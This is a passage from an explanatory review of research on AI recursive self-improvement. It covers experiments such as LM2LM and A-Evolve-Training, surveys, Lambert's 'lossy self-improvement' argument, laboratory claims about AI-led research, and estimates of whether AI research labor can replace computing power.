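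Gains slowed overall across four training runs. In one run, the share of easier tasks solved within eight attempts rose by 6.4 points in the first round and 2.3 in the second, though the gains on harder tasks grew slightly, from 3.2 to 3.9 points. In all four runs, the original model overtook the trained one when both had 64 attempts. The experiment used one small model and a few rounds, so it is weak evidence about much longer training.

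#### A model that proposes experiments

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) present LM2LM, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a 27-billion-parameter model to improve small language models by proposing changes to their design or training. Testing 25,600 proposals could take more than a million GPU-hours, so a second language model predicts each result from records of real experiments, and the prediction serves as the reward. The researchers periodically run some of the proposals with the highest predicted results and add the outcomes to the records.

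On new tasks with ordinary language models, LM2LM's proposals reduced the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.006 for GPT-6 Sol with 300 experimental records in its prompt. But LM2LM won only 51.7% of direct comparisons with GPT-6 Sol. Without new experiments, the predictions eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. The model got better at improving other models, but it did not improve itself, and people designed its training recipe.

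#### What the surveys find

Chen and colleagues separate bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the improvement process. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind. One of the systems closest to a closed loop, A-Evolve-Training, ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. When its internal test score stopped matching the outside score, the system changed how it chose experiments. People had set the goal and the range of changes it could make.

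A later survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that some systems can improve how they produce updates in limited settings, but reports no demonstration of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

#### Lossy gains or acceleration

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the reinforcement learning textbook, expects AI to become central to AI development without causing runaway growth. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, gains that grow with each generation, and no friction that slows the process. Lambert thinks friction will break all three assumptions and make progress closer to linear than exponential, which in the terms used above means m would stay near 1.

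Automated research works best on a single measure, such as a model's test loss, but a good model requires many changes that work together. A lower loss also does not guarantee a more useful model. Lambert expects more of the agents' work to be repetitive as a laboratory adds agents and computing power.

The leading laboratories expect AI to do much more of the work of improving models. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a given task from a general instruction under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do tasks that take a few days, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's models.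 The companies' forecasts are hard to compare because some use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any AI contribution to better models, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process.

Anthropic's figure shows how much of the work AI leads, but not whether each generation of models brings larger gains than the last. AI could do most of the research and m could still stay below 1, if the difficulty of the remaining problems grew faster than the efficiency of the research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argues in the ABC News article that research will speed up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

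How much that speed helps depends on whether research labor can replace computing power. Chen and colleagues cite estimates by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four laboratories for 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, labor can replace computing power, so AI researchers could accelerate progress without more chips. In the other, which accounts for the size of the largest training runs, progress requires both, so additional AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.
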